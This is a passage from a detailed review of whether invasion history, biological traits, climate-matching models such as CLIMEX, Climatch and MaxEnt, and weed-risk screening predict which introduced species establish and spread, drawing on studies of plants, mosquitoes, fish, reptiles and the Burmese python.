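The model ranked an established species above one of the others 85% of the time. For introduction, the figure was 82%. At the cutoff the researchers chose, the model correctly flagged 85% of the established species (about 25) and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest (about 35). They chose the cutoff that best separated these same species, so the model would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

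Some of the false alarms may later prove correct. *Culex vishnui* has no record of introduction, but the model gave it an 89% probability of having one, higher than for any mosquito that has been introduced. Of the 140 species without an established population abroad, 123 have no recorded introduction, so they may be able to establish abroad but never have had the opportunity. Pabst and colleagues recommend watching 17 species that scored high for both introduction and establishment.

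The misses are easier to judge. The researchers fitted four models, two for all dates and two for events after 1950, and 15 species with a record of introduction or establishment were missed by at least one of them. Most were minor cases, since seven had never established and six had done so in only one or two regions. But the 15 include *Anopheles darlingi*, an important carrier of malaria in South America, to which one model gave an 8% chance of being established abroad. The model for recent introductions also narrowly missed *Aedes japonicus*, which has become invasive within the past few decades. Pabst and colleagues suggest that one explanation for such cases is chance transport, which a list of a mosquito's traits doesn't capture.

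Being native to Asia was the strongest predictor of introduction. The researchers think this partly reflects trade, since Asian ports ship large quantities of the tyres and plants in which mosquitoes lay their eggs. But most of the models' accuracy does not come from geography. Without predictors such as native continent, they still ranked pairs correctly 76 to 82% of the time, compared with 78 to 85% for the full versions. Breeding in human-made containers is a trait with an obvious link to introduction, because eggs laid in old tyres travel with the tyres.

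### Close relatives and careful measurements

Traits predict invasions best when the species have much in common and the data are good, as with the pines. Grotkopp and Rejmánek grew 15 invasive and 13 non-invasive alien woody species, and reported in 2007 that the invasive species had faster-growing seedlings than their non-invasive relatives. Woody plants in general may be more predictable than herbs. Nunez-Mir and colleagues analysed 622 plants that are invasive in the United States, using three measures of success: local abundance, the number of ecological regions occupied and the total area occupied. Their models explained 34 to 52% of the variation in success among woody species, but only 19 to 25% among herbs.

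All 622 species were already invaders, so these figures concern which invaders do best, not how well the same traits would separate invaders from harmless plants. The models also included native range size and time since introduction. Still, the contrast between the two groups suggests that a model fitted to trees and herbs together would mix different relationships. For instance, abundant woody invaders tended to tolerate dry, alkaline soils, while abundant herbs tended to prefer wetter, more acidic ones.

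Good measurements can partly make up for comparing distantly related species. The Czech herbs came from 32 families, and adding a species' family or genus to the model barely improved it. Moravcová and colleagues credit the model's success to traits that most databases lack, such as seed output and the ability to cling to fur, which they had measured by the same methods for nearly every species. Collecting such data for every plant in a nursery catalogue would take years.

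Some of the trait data also comes too late to help an official. The researchers counted seeds per square metre in the densest Czech stands they could find of each species, which nobody could have done before the plant had established in the Czech Republic. A plant that is thriving in a new country also forms denser stands, which produce more seed per square metre, so the measurement may partly reflect the success it is supposed to predict.

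## Studies that tested history and traits together

To test whether a plant's traits or its record abroad better predicts invasion, researchers need both kinds of information about the same species. Reichard and Hamilton (1997), in *Predicting Invasions of Woody Plants Introduced into North America*, collected both for trees, shrubs and vines introduced to the continent before 1930. They concluded that the most reliable single predictor was whether a species was known to invade elsewhere.

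### Woody plants in North America

Reichard and Hamilton called a species invasive if it maintained populations outside cultivation, which Richardson and colleagues call naturalised. They found 235 such species by checking a government list of plants against herbarium collections and what land managers knew, and classed 76 of them as pests. For comparison, they used old nursery and seed catalogues to find 114 species that Americans could buy before 1930 but that nobody had recorded growing wild since. They assumed that sixty years is long enough for an invasion to become apparent. Given the lags in Hawaii and Brandenburg, a few of the 114 may still become invasive.

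They then consulted 175 sources to find out how each species grows and reproduces and where it comes from. A conference paper on the same plants, *What Traits Distinguish Invasive Plants from Non-invasive Plants?* (Reichard, 1996), gives the main differences between the invasive and non-invasive species.

| Attribute | Invaders | Non-invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Invades elsewhere | 54% | 15% |
| Native to another part of North America | 3% | 25% |
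| Hybrid between two species | 1% | 11% |
| Spreads without seed | 44% | 23% |
| Seeds germinate without special treatment | 51% | 30% |
| Shortest time to first reproduction, average | 4.0 years | 6.9 years |
| Time fruit stays on the plant, average | 4.5 months | 2.6 months |

Invading elsewhere separated invaders from non-invaders more sharply than any other attribute, judging by the size of the test statistic. The contrast was even larger in central California, where 45 of 58 invaders (78%) had a record of invading elsewhere, compared with one of 14 non-invaders.

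No single attribute separates all the invasive species from the rest, so Reichard and Hamilton combined attributes in a discriminant function, the kind of weighted sum that Rejmánek and Richardson used for pines. They fitted it to 149 randomly chosen species and tested it on another 58. They used a statistical procedure to choose ten attributes. A species was more likely to be classed as invasive if it had invaded elsewhere, spread without seed, had both sexes in each flower or held its fruit for a long time. It was less likely to be if it was evergreen, flowered in winter, had seeds that need a cold spell, was of hybrid origin, or was native to temperate Asia or another part of North America.

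The record had only the fourth-largest weight in this sum. It could still be the best single predictor, because a weight reflects what an attribute adds once the other nine are in the sum. If a record of invasion partly reflects the ability to spread from roots, the weight for that ability includes some of the record's predictive value.

The researchers also fitted classification trees, the method that Moravcová and colleagues later used on Czech herbs. Their simplified tree used four attributes (North American origin, hybrid origin, invading elsewhere and spreading without seed) and classified 76% of the species correctly. A second tree, for flowering plants of temperate regions only, did not use the record of invasions elsewhere. It cleared hybrids and North American natives and flagged everything else. Because this rule flags nearly all foreign plants, it caught 96% of the invaders but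 cleared only 45% of the non-invaders.

### Leaving out the record

Reichard and Hamilton refitted the discriminant function without the record of past invasions to see how much the results depended on it. They report the results as percentages, which are easy to convert back to counts.

| Correctly classified | With "invades elsewhere" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Invaders | 33 of 34 (97.1%) | 29 of 33 (87.9%) |
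| Non-invaders | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) |
| All test species | 50 of 58 (86.2%) | 39 of 51 (76.5%) |

Including the record seems to raise accuracy by about ten percentage points, but with so few test species that could be luck. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* species, roughly the typical size of its chance error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 4.5 points for the model with the record (50 of 58) and 5.9 points for the model without it (39 of 51). The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 7.5 points. The observed gap of 9.7 points is 1.3 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 points in favour of the model without the record to 24 points in favour of the model with it. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five. A test would need about 250 species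 per model to detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

The models also classified different sets of species. Reichard and Hamilton dropped a species from a model if they lacked data on any attribute the model used. The model without the invasion record used only six attributes, so it could include 284 species, compared with 207 for the full model. A better design would test both models on the same species and count those that only one model classifies correctly.

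The percentages are probably too high, because Reichard divided the species at random five times and kept the model that made the fewest errors on its test species. If all five models were equally good, choosing the one with the fewest errors would raise its score by up to about five points. This would affect the gap between the two models less if she chose both in the same way.

The record may not have produced the whole gap. Reichard and Hamilton fitted another version of the model to temperate flowering plants, leaving out conifers and the species of southern Florida. This version still used the record, but it correctly classified only 13 of 23 non-invaders (57%), hardly better than the model without the record. So the full model's better performance on non-invaders may come partly from conifers and Florida plants that were easy to classify.

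The fit to the original species also suggests that the invasion record contributed little. Reichard and Hamilton write that the full model explained 67% of the variance and the model without the record explained 63%. But these numbers are correlations, which must be squared to give the share of variance explained, about 44% and 40%.

The full model missed only one invader, *Celastrus orbiculatus* (oriental bittersweet), an aggressive vine of woods, wetlands and riverbanks in the eastern and midwestern United States. It had half of the characteristics of an invader in the model, but three things counted against it. It was not known to have invaded anywhere else, it has male and female flowers on separate plants, and it comes from temperate Asia.

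Bittersweet's Asian origin should hardly have mattered, since 30% of the invaders and 32% of the non-invaders come from temperate Asia. Reichard and Hamilton call that association misleading. Bittersweet's lack of any known earlier invasion is harder to correct for, and a model that relies more heavily on history will miss more species like it.

Reichard and Hamilton built a decision tree for officials with three outcomes: admit, refuse, or hold for further study. The first question is whether the species invades elsewhere. Of 204 invaders with enough information, the tree refused 85% and admitted only three, all of them minor. It admitted 46% of the non-invaders. Without the branch that uses the invasion record, the tree still admitted only eight invaders (7%), although 89 species lacked the information needed for this second trial. The researchers had chosen the version of the tree that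 made the fewest errors on these same species, so these figures overstate its accuracy. Other researchers have since tested it on plants elsewhere.

### The record by itself

From Reichard's counts we can calculate how well an official would do if she used only the record of past invasions, which none of these models tests. Suppose she refuses every plant known to invade elsewhere and admits the rest. She stops 126 of the 235 invaders and wrongly refuses 17 of the 114 non-invaders. The table compares her results with those of the two discriminant models. The last column assumes that 10% of the species she assesses would invade.

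| Information used | Invaders flagged | Non-invaders cleared | Average of the two | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 54% | 85% | 69% | 29% |
| Six other attributes | 88% | 56% | 72% | 18% |
| Record and nine others | 97% | 71% | 84% | 27% |

On this average, where a coin toss would score 50%, the record alone does about as well as six other attributes combined, even though it is a single yes-or-no question. The record misses nearly half of the invaders, while the other attributes catch most of them but also flag nearly half of the harmless plants. These different mistakes are probably why combining the record with the other attributes works better than using either alone. The plants the full model flags are about as likely to be invaders as those the record flags, and the full model catches nearly twice as many invaders.

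Accuracy alone is misleading here too. Calling every plant an invader would be right for 67% of Reichard and Hamilton's species, while predicting from the record of past invasions would be right for only 64%.

This comparison probably favours the record a little. Reichard compiled the attributes in the early 1990s for plants that had reached North America before 1930, so the record may include invasions abroad that happened after the plants arrived. The record may also partly reflect propagule pressure, since people grow popular garden plants in many countries.

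### Weeds in Australia and New England

Reichard cites earlier work that linked past invasions to success among birds in Hawaii, insects and vertebrates, and a 1993 study by Scott and Panetta of southern African plants in Australia. The Australian study supports only part of the claim. According to Reichard and Hamilton, Scott and Panetta used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each predictor while holding the others constant. Taxonomic and geographic variables predicted which plants became weeds of farmland, but no variable predicted which became weeds of natural vegetation, the kind of invasion the North American study was meant to prevent.

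In their review *Progress in invasion biology*, Kolar and Lodge (2001) found that plants were more likely to be invasive if they had a history of invasion and could reproduce without seed. For birds, establishment depended on the number of individuals released and the number of releases. They cautioned that the quantitative studies covered only a few groups of organisms. Reichard and Hamilton's tree also includes both plant predictors, but the review probably drew on that study, so the two are probably not independent confirmations.

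*Invasive plants and their ecological strategies* (Herron, Martine and colleagues, 2007) compared 33 woody species known to be invasive in New England with 215 foreign woody species not known to be invasive there. Its statistical model estimated the effects of traits separately for trees, shrubs and vines. The four most effective predictors were being invasive elsewhere, fast growth, the range of latitudes a species occupies in its native region, and growth form. History was again among the best predictors, along with traits that an official could also look up.

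The New England model correctly classified 204 of the 215 non-invaders (95%) but only 22 of the 33 invaders (67%). Reichard and Hamilton's models were instead less accurate for non-invaders than for invaders. One likely reason for the difference is that only 13% of the New England plants were invaders, and a model fitted to make few errors overall will tend to predict the more common outcome. To explain her own results, Reichard suggests that there may be more ways for a plant to fail than to invade, which would make failures harder to describe.

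The model correctly classified 91% of the New England species, compared with 87% for a rule that classifies every species as harmless. It is more useful than that small improvement suggests, because two-thirds of the species it flagged (22 of 33) were invaders. Herron and colleagues also identified several species that they think may become invasive in New England later. If they are right, some of the 11 false alarms may turn out to be correct predictions.

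### Fish in the Great Lakes and Taiwan

Fish are a useful check because a predictor that works for shrubs may reflect how gardeners choose plants. Kolar and Lodge (2002), in *Ecological Predictions and Risk Assessment for Alien Fishes in North America*, modelled which fishes introduced to the Great Lakes had established, spread quickly or become a nuisance. Their models were right 87 to 94% of the time. The top split in their classification tree for establishment used a trait, how fast the fish grows relative to its body length.

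They also made predictions that could later prove wrong. *Study Identifies Foreign Fish That May Invade Great Lakes*, an Associated Press report by Recer, describes a list of 22 fishes from the Caspian and Black Seas that could become established if ships carried them over in ballast water. Kolar told the agency that at least five could become nuisances.

The Great Lakes data covered only 45 species, so the high accuracy should be treated with some caution. Keller and colleagues later applied several decision-tree methods to the same fishes and to 87 species from California. *Determinants of establishment success* (Liang, Walther and Shieh, 2020) gives the accuracy of those models as 54 to 78%.

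Liang and colleagues' own study is the clearest case of another predictor outperforming invasion history. It covered 118 freshwater fishes imported into Taiwan, 26 of which had established in the wild by the end of 2014. They recorded 17 variables for each fish, including its maximum length, the number of eggs it produces, the temperatures it tolerates and the number of other countries where it had established. Their best method, gradient boosting, combines a series of small decision trees into one model. They fitted it to half of the species, and it was right for 93% of the other half.

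The most important variable was whether people farm the fish for food or trade, followed closely by its maximum length. The number of countries where it had already established came third. Farming alone predicted establishment nearly as well as the whole model. Of the 22 farmed species, 19 had established, compared with seven of the other 96. Predicting that every farmed fish would establish and every other fish would fail would therefore have been right for 108 of the 118 species, or 92%.

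Farming, though, is mostly a measure of a species' opportunity to escape, not a biological trait. Liang and colleagues suggest that floods during typhoons wash fish out of Taiwan's ponds. They could not tell which imported species had ever reached a river, because many releases are secret and illegal, so a fish that never left its aquarium counts as a failure along with one that escaped and died. This gives a large advantage to any predictor of escape, such as farming. They tried to allow for this by repeatedly comparing the established fishes with 26 others drawn at random, but a random draw can't identify which fishes had escaped.

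History may also rank low partly because it overlaps with farming. Fish farmers in many countries raise the same species, so a fish farmed in Taiwan has probably escaped from ponds elsewhere too. If a model already includes whether people farm the fish, its record abroad adds less information. When considered on its own, the number of countries where a fish had established differed clearly between successes and failures in all 1,000 random comparisons.

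### Counting the studies that agree

In 2008 Hayes and Barry combined 49 studies that had tested 115 characteristics in seven groups (birds, fish, insects, mammals, plants, shellfish, and reptiles with amphibians). They counted how often each characteristic was statistically significantly associated with success. Only three were consistently associated with establishment, both within groups and across them: a match of climate or habitat, a history of success elsewhere, and the number of individuals arriving or released. At least four independent data sets supported each of the three, and no study contradicted them.

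Requiring several independent data sets is a good safeguard against chance results. If all 115 characteristics were useless and researchers tested each once at the usual 5% level, about six would still appear significant. A useless characteristic has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing significant in the same direction in four out of four data sets.

History has less support in the synthesis at later stages of invasion. Across groups, only climate or habitat match was consistently associated with how far a species spread, and no single group had two independent data sets supporting that association. In plants, several reproductive traits were associated with success, mostly with abundance in the new region, but no other group shared them.

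The last result is partly built into the method. Most traits, such as leaf area or egg number, can be measured only in some groups of species, so studies can't confirm their importance across all groups. Any species can have a record of past introductions, so history can be tested and confirmed in every group.

Counting significant results also ignores effect size. A trivial difference in a study of 2,000 species counts as much as a large one, and a small study may miss a real effect. If a predictor works everywhere but each study has only a 40% chance of detecting it, ten studies will yield about four positive results, and a reader will probably call the evidence inconsistent. The count can also depend on which comparison is used. In Reichard and Hamilton's data, the contrast between 54% and 15% strongly favours history, but the ten-point gap between their models is not significant.

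Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac (2006), in *Propagule pressure*, scanned the abstracts of about 1,000 articles and found 79 studies that compared successful invaders with other species. A history of invasion was positively associated with success in all six cases that tested it. No other characteristic with at least as many cases did as well. But they drew no conclusion about history, because they required an expected count of at least three for each possible result (positive, negative or no difference), and six cases spread evenly over three results give only two.

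Six out of six would still be unlikely if history were useless and every study had reported its results. But Colautti and colleagues used only results mentioned in abstracts, and they acknowledge that this probably leaves out many findings of no difference. They also grouped invasion history with wide distribution elsewhere, so some of the six cases may not concern past invasions. Propagule pressure had a positive association in 13 of 15 comparisons, but most studies of other characteristics did not account for it.

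*Predicting establishment success for alien reptiles and amphibians* (Bomford, Kraus and colleagues, 2008) tested Hayes and Barry's findings (Barry worked on both papers) on species introduced to Britain, California and Florida. Species that established there had higher success rates elsewhere than species that failed, and the climate was closer to that of their existing ranges. A model that combined these two predictors with the success rates of each species' genus and family correctly predicted the outcome for about 78 to 80% of species held back from the fitting, compared with about 63% for predicting failure every time.

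Their worldwide records also show why it matters how a study measures history. All 34 species that people had taken to more than ten countries, states or provinces had established in at least one. About half of all introductions in the records succeeded, so even an average species would almost certainly succeed at least once in eleven attempts. Knowing only that a widely introduced species has established somewhere abroad therefore reveals little about it. A success rate is more informative because it counts failures too. Liang and colleagues used the number of countries where a fish had established, which can be high just because people have taken it to many countries.

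### What "most reliable" amounts to

A predictor is useful in a new place only if its effect has the same direction there, and the effects of many traits change direction. In New England, wind-dispersed seeds made a tree more likely to be invasive but a shrub or vine less likely. In Taiwan, larger fishes were more likely to establish, whereas a worldwide analysis of 1,424 fish introductions by Ruesink, which Liang and colleagues discuss, found higher success in families with smaller bodies. In Reichard and Hamilton's model of North America, plants from temperate Asia were less likely to be invasive, although many invaders of the southeastern United States come from there. None of these studies found that species with a record of success elsewhere were less likely to establish or invade, although that record sometimes had no detectable effect, as with Australia's weeds of natural vegetation.

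That is the best reason to accept the National Research Council's conclusion, with some limits. Invasion history is the most dependable single fact about a species for predicting establishment, and it applies to more kinds of organism than any biological trait. It isn't the top predictor in every data set, as the Taiwanese fishes show, and the evidence is thinner for spread than for establishment. Traits are also still useful. In the North American data, several attributes together predicted as well as history did, and a model that used both identified far more invaders than history alone.

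Invasion history can also be used only where it has been recorded. Bomford and colleagues warn that information about earlier introductions and the numbers released is often missing for reptiles and amphibians. They therefore think climate match is the most broadly reliable of Hayes and Barry's three predictors for these animals.

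## Climate-matching models and how well they transfer to new regions

An official can calculate a climate match for a species that nobody has moved, as long as someone has recorded where it lives. The spread of plants between regions with similar climates gives some reason to trust the result. The National Research Council committee points out that many species native to the shores of the Mediterranean have naturalised in coastal southern California and Chile, south-western Australia and the Cape of Good Hope, which have similar climates. Species from each of those four regions have also naturalised in at least one of the others.

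### Three ways to score a match

CLIMEX is a computer model that ecologists use to predict where pests, and the organisms released to control them, could live. It holds monthly averages of temperature, humidity and rainfall for about 2,500 places. Its "Match Climates" mode compares the climates of different places without any information about a species. For example, a user can check how closely Honolulu resembles Tahiti in winter minimum temperature alone, or in all the variables over the whole year.

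CLIMEX's "Compare Locations" mode estimates how well a place's climate suits a species. The user enters what the species tolerates, judging from its present range, experiments and its life cycle, such as whether an insect lies dormant in winter. Experiments can matter a great deal, because a plant may survive frosts in a growth chamber that it never meets in its native range. CLIMEX converts monthly climate averages to weekly ones, then estimates week by week how well the species would grow and how much cold, heat, drought or waterlogging would harm it. It combines these estimates into an index from 0 to 100.

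Climatch, an Australian government tool, uses only the distance between the climates of weather stations. For a target station and a source station within the species' range, the distance is

*d* = √( (1/*k*) × Σ ((target − source) / *σ*)² ),

where *k* is the number of climate variables, Σ means adding up over all of them, and *σ* is the standard deviation of each variable across stations worldwide. Dividing by *σ* puts degrees and millimetres on the same scale. The score is 10 × (1 − *d*), rounded down, with a minimum of 0. Each target station keeps the score from whichever source station is closest to it in climate.

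Suppose the target has a mean temperature of 20°C and 1,200 mm of rain a year, and the worldwide standard deviations are 8°C and 800 mm (figures invented for illustration). One source station has 26°C and 1,280 mm. It differs from the target by 6/8 = 0.75 and 80/800 = 0.1 standard deviations, so *d* = √((0.5625 + 0.01)/2) ≈ 0.54 and the score is 4. Another station has 22°C and 720 mm. It differs by 0.25 and 0.6, so *d* ≈ 0.46 and the score is 5. The target gets the higher score, 5.

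Averaging over climate variables can hide a fatal mismatch. Climatch normally uses 16 variables. If a place differs from the source by 1.6 standard deviations in one of them and matches perfectly in the other 15, *d* is 0.4 and the place still scores 6, even if that variable is winter temperature and the difference would kill the species.

Correlative distribution models start from a list of places where people have found a species. The researcher looks up the climate at each place, describes the range of climates the species occupies (its climatic niche) and maps where else those climates occur. Peterson (2003), in *Predicting the Geography of Species' Invasions via Ecological Niche Modeling*, describes BIOCLIM as one of the simplest versions. If a species lives where the mean temperature is 20 to 22°C and rainfall is 100 to 200 mm, BIOCLIM trims both ranges slightly and accepts any place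 that falls within them.

A popular alternative, MaxEnt, gives each place a suitability score by comparing the climate at recorded sites with the climate at background points. The researcher draws these points from a wider area, and the species may or may not live there. The researcher must then choose a cutoff for calling a place suitable, such as the lowest score at any recorded site.

### Predicting where, and predicting whether

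Peterson's main example is *Hydrilla verticillata*, an Asian water plant that obstructs boats and displaces native plants in North America. He and his colleagues fitted a model to 30 records from the plant's native range, using a program that makes random changes to a set of rules and keeps the changes that improve its predictions. The model classified south-eastern North America as suitable. Its predictions matched 247 of the watersheds that hydrilla had invaded, whereas random sets of the same number of watersheds matched 90 to 130.

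That is a good result for a map drawn from Asian and Pacific records. But hydrilla was already known to have invaded North America, so the test shows only that the model could predict where hydrilla would invade. An official deciding whether to admit a plant also needs to know how often species fail to invade regions with a suitable climate, and a test on a successful invader can't measure that.

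Tests that include failed introductions are more useful, and they also support climate matching. A close climate match was associated with establishment in both Bomford and colleagues' work on reptiles and amphibians and the data on Great Lakes fishes.

### Where a species lives and where it could live

Johnson grass is native to the subtropics but has spread into southern Canada. According to the National Research Council committee, that is far beyond the climates anyone would have predicted from its native range.

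The usual explanation is that a species doesn't live everywhere it could. According to Peterson, it may never have crossed an ocean or a mountain range to reach a suitable area, it may have died out there, or a competitor may keep it out. A species' fundamental niche is the range of climates where it could live if nothing else limited it, and its realised niche is the range of climates it actually occupies. A range map shows only the realised niche. When people move a species, they carry it past the barriers to its travel and may leave its competitors and diseases behind.

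The best-documented case of climate-matching models failing to transfer is spotted knapweed, a European herb that reached western North America in the 1890s and now infests more than three million hectares there. In *Evidence of climatic niche shift during biological invasion* (2007), Broennimann, Treier and colleagues gathered 275 records of the plant from Europe and 1,685 from western North America. They fitted models to the European records with eight techniques, repeated each technique 100 times, and used the models to predict where the plant grows in America.

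Even the best technique ranked a place with knapweed above a random place only about 60% of the time. Most of the others did no better than chance, and some did worse. Models fitted in America performed just as badly in Europe. Most of the American populations grow in drier climates than any European population. Broennimann and colleagues could not tell whether the plant had evolved or had merely escaped the insects, soil diseases and competitors that confined it in Europe.

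The European models correctly rated Victoria in British Columbia, where knapweed first arrived, as highly suitable. The first specimen from Ravalli in Montana dates from 1920, about 30 years after that arrival, and many records from dry habitats followed. An official using the European map could have predicted that the plant would establish but would have badly misjudged how far it would spread.

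### How common are niche shifts?

Knapweed turned out to be an extreme case. *Climatic niche shifts are rare among terrestrial plant invaders* (Petitpierre, Kueffer and colleagues, 2012) compared the native and invaded climates of 50 plants that people had moved between Eurasia and North America. It separated two differences that earlier studies had often combined. Expansion is the share of a plant's invaded distribution in climates it doesn't occupy at home, and unfilling is the share of its native niche it hasn't yet occupied abroad.

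A plant might occupy ten types of climate at home and eight abroad, seven of them shared. One of its eight climates abroad is new, so its expansion is 12.5%. Three of its ten home climates are ones it has not reached abroad, so its unfilling is 30%. The real calculation also allows for how densely the plant occurs in each climate and how common that climate is. Unfilling may only mean that the invasion is recent, but expansion shows that the native range was a poor guide to where the plant could live.

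Only seven of the 50 plants (14%) had more than 10% expansion, and only knapweed had more than 50%, but 24 had more than 10% unfilling. When Petitpierre and colleagues fitted models to the native ranges, the models predicted the invaded range poorly for just ten species.

A larger study, *Climatic niche shifts are common in introduced plants* (2017), found the opposite, with shifts in 65 to 100% of 815 species across five continents, depending on the measure. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how a shift is defined. In Kester (2025), *Quantifying Niche Expansions in Introduced Plant Species in North America*, a niche shift occurs whenever the climates a plant occupies abroad differ from those it occupies at home. By that definition, a plant that has not yet spread into the colder climates it tolerates at home could count as shifted, because its average climate is warmer abroad.

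Petitpierre and colleagues also counted expansion only into climates that exist in both regions. If a European plant thrives in an American climate that Europe lacks, nobody can tell from its distribution whether the plant has changed or could always have lived there. Excluding these cases is sensible when studying whether niches change, but they still matter to an official, because a forecast based on European records may miss such places whether or not the plant has changed.

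The ten poor predictions out of 50 are more informative for forecasting than the count of niche shifts. They suggest that native-range models work tolerably for most well-known plant invaders of the northern continents, but fail often enough that a poor climate match doesn't guarantee a species won't invade.

Reptiles and amphibians may be harder to predict. *Challenges in Identifying Sites Climatically Matched to the Native Ranges* (Rodda, Jarnevich and Reed, 2011) reports that their climate models have mostly transferred poorly in the few tests done, and that most introduced populations occupy a wider range of climates than in their native range. One example is the Madagascar giant day gecko, now established in Florida. *In situ adaptation and ecological release facilitate the occupied niche expansion* (Fieldsend, Dubos and colleagues, 2021) attributes the gecko's expansion into new climates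 partly to adaptation after it arrived and partly to release from ecological limits on its range in Madagascar.

### Two maps of the Burmese python

Researchers who agree about where a species lives can still produce very different forecasts of where it could spread. In 2008 the US Fish and Wildlife Service asked for advice on restricting imports of nine giant constrictor snakes. One was the Indian python, whose Burmese subspecies had escaped from the pet trade and was breeding in the Everglades. Rodda, Jarnevich and Reed, of the US Geological Survey, had just published a map of where else in the country the climate might suit it. The matching area stretched across the south and up both coasts, as far as Delaware and Oregon.

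They had taken average monthly temperature and rainfall from 149 places in the snake's Asian range, mostly weather stations, and drawn a boundary around the combinations that occurred there. They assumed the snake could shelter underground for three or four months of winter, so extreme cold in those months didn't count against a place.

Pyron, Burbrink and Guiher (2008), in *Claims of Potential Expansion throughout the U.S. by Invasive Python Species*, replied with a map showing a much smaller suitable area. They fitted MaxEnt to 90 records of the snake itself, using 19 climate variables that included seasonal extremes. Only southern Florida and the far south of Texas came out as suitable. They found it persuasive that a model fitted only to Asian records had picked out the one area where the pythons were breeding. They also objected that the rival map included Afghanistan, Borneo and Arabia,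 where nobody has recorded the snake in modern times.

The Fish and Wildlife Service received 55,600 comments on its proposals, and most of the criticism concerned the python's climate match. Rodda and colleagues then reran the MaxEnt model and found that four of the 90 records belonged to a different species, the blood python. The table shows four of their models, each differing in one way from the model in the row above.

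| Change | Parameters | Test score | Matching areas in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyron and colleagues' 90 records, background from the whole world | 62 | 0.97 | Southern tips of Florida and Texas |
| Four blood python records removed | 59 | 0.97 | Gulf Coast, Atlantic coast to North Carolina, Pacific coast from northern California to Alaska, some inland sites |
| Background from the native region only | 56 | 0.70 | Mostly the interior, plus peninsular Florida |
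| Simpler model | 10 | 0.62 | Mainly peninsular Florida and coastal Texas |

The test score is the chance that a model rates a held-back python site above a background point. The first two rows have the same score, although one map stops in Texas and the other reaches Alaska. A high score is also easy to get when the background points come from the whole world, since almost any model will rate a Burmese forest above Greenland.

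More fundamentally, the test uses sites in the native range, so a model scores well by describing where the snake lives now. Rodda and colleagues argue that a model can pass this test and still be wrong about where the snake could live. They think simple models are safer for forecasting invasions, because a model with 60 parameters and 90 records will fit chance features of the native range. They also point out that collectors tended to find pythons near coasts, ports and large rivers, where giant snakes were easier to ship. That may be why several models rated maritime climates as more suitable.

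Rodda and colleagues' criticism of the MaxEnt map is convincing, but it does little to confirm their own map. Only two of their six MaxEnt models passed their checks for plausibility: the simpler model in the last row and an almost identical one that kept the four mistaken records. Both give a map much closer to Pyron and colleagues' than to the broad one from 2008. Neither model rules out the interior, though, because much of it has climates outside the range used to fit the models, and the researchers made no judgment about those areas. Rodda and colleagues' method gave nearly the same range of suitable climates when they used different records, but its assumption about how pythons survive winter could still be wrong.

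Pyron and colleagues note that people kept pythons as pets all over the country, yet the snakes had established themselves only in the Everglades. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the Florida population was still spreading when Rodda and colleagues wrote, and its range at the time could not show where the climate would stop it.

### Adding records from invaded regions

Rodda and colleagues recommend that climate-matching models include records from places a species has already invaded. The native range provides one sample of the climates the species can occupy, and each successful introduction adds another. The common house gecko, *Hemidactylus frenatus*, for example, has colonised new regions dozens of times.

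For spotted knapweed, models fitted to both European and American records predicted the extent of the American invasion better than models fitted to European records alone. This is expected, since the combined models already included American records. But they could also help an official in a third country recognise a dry grassland as suitable for knapweed, which the European records alone would not have shown. *Modeling the distributions of tegu lizards in native and potential invasive ranges* likewise explains that combining records from native and invaded ranges captures more of the environments a species can occupy.

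In Climatch, adding source stations can raise a target's score but never lower it, because Climatch scores each target by its closest match. Suppose the species in the earlier example has since invaded a place with 19°C and 1,120 mm of rain. The target's distance from its closest match falls to about 0.11, and its score rises from 5 to 8. The score rises only because the species has succeeded somewhere else, since the target's climate and the species' biology haven't changed.

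When researchers match climate to a species' whole present range, they are partly using its invasion history. A study that compares climate matching with invasion history may therefore credit climate with information that came from a past invasion. A population that survives in a new climate shows that the species can live there, but the species' absence from another climate is weak evidence that it can't live there if it is still spreading or has reached the edge of an island. Many potential invaders have never established outside their native range, so only their native records are available.

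### Surviving in a place and invading it

The National Research Council committee warned that a similar climate does not ensure that a species will persist, "much less that it will become invasive." CLIMEX does not measure the harm a species would do. It also uses average weather, but a single hard frost or long drought can wipe out a small population.

Many plants can survive in a region without becoming invasive. Hawaii's climate presumably suited most of the ornamentals grown in its gardens at least tolerably, even allowing for watering and shelter, yet few had become weeds by 1999, even among the older introductions. Flagging every plant that could survive there would therefore produce mostly false alarms.

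Human activity explains some of what climate does not. GBIF's *What makes a successful invader?* summarises a 2016 study by Bellard and colleagues, who modelled the distributions of 95 of the world's worst invasive species. Human factors such as population density and distance to an airport mattered for more species than climate did, but temperature and rainfall were still the most important predictors of invasion success.

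In *Predictor importance in habitat suitability models for invasive terrestrial plants*, Williams, Shadwell and colleagues (2024) examined models of 220 plants in the mainland United States, fitted with five algorithms per plant. The modellers chose predictors from 53 candidates covering climate, soil, water, plant cover and human disturbance. To measure how much a model relied on a predictor, the researchers shuffled that predictor's values between sites and checked how much worse the model became at distinguishing sites where the plant had been recorded from background sites. The models generally relied most on how much people had modified the land and on the minimum winter temperature.

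The importance of human modification could reflect disturbed ground favouring these plants, people bringing more of them to towns and farms, or botanists looking there more often. The models describe plants that are already invasive in the United States, so Williams and colleagues' results help managers decide where to search for those plants, but don't show how well an official could separate future invaders from harmless plants.

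Peterson, a strong advocate of climate matching, holds that ecologists can predict with considerable confidence where an invasion can spread. But he finds that few, if any, known factors consistently predict which species will invade. The list of these factors is short, consisting mainly of weedy characteristics and a prior history of successful invasion.

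## Screening systems tested on species with known outcomes

Many quarantine services assess a species by asking about its climate, traits and history and adding up the answers. The best-known system of this kind is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment (WRA), which Australia has used since 1997 to assess plants new to the country.

Before then, officials checked each proposed import against a list of prohibited plants. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, a 1996 government review found that this list did not do enough to keep out new weeds and recommended a list of permitted plants instead. Since 1998 the law has barred every plant species not on the permitted list. A new species is added only if the WRA rates it as having a low risk of becoming a weed.

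At first, 2,913 entries on the permitted list named a whole genus and so allowed species that nobody had assessed. By the end of 2006 the department had replaced these entries with the species already growing in Australia. A plant's relatives are a poor guide to whether it will invade. Researchers found 12 genera of water plants in American trade that contained both invaders and harmless species.

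### Forty-nine questions and two cut-offs

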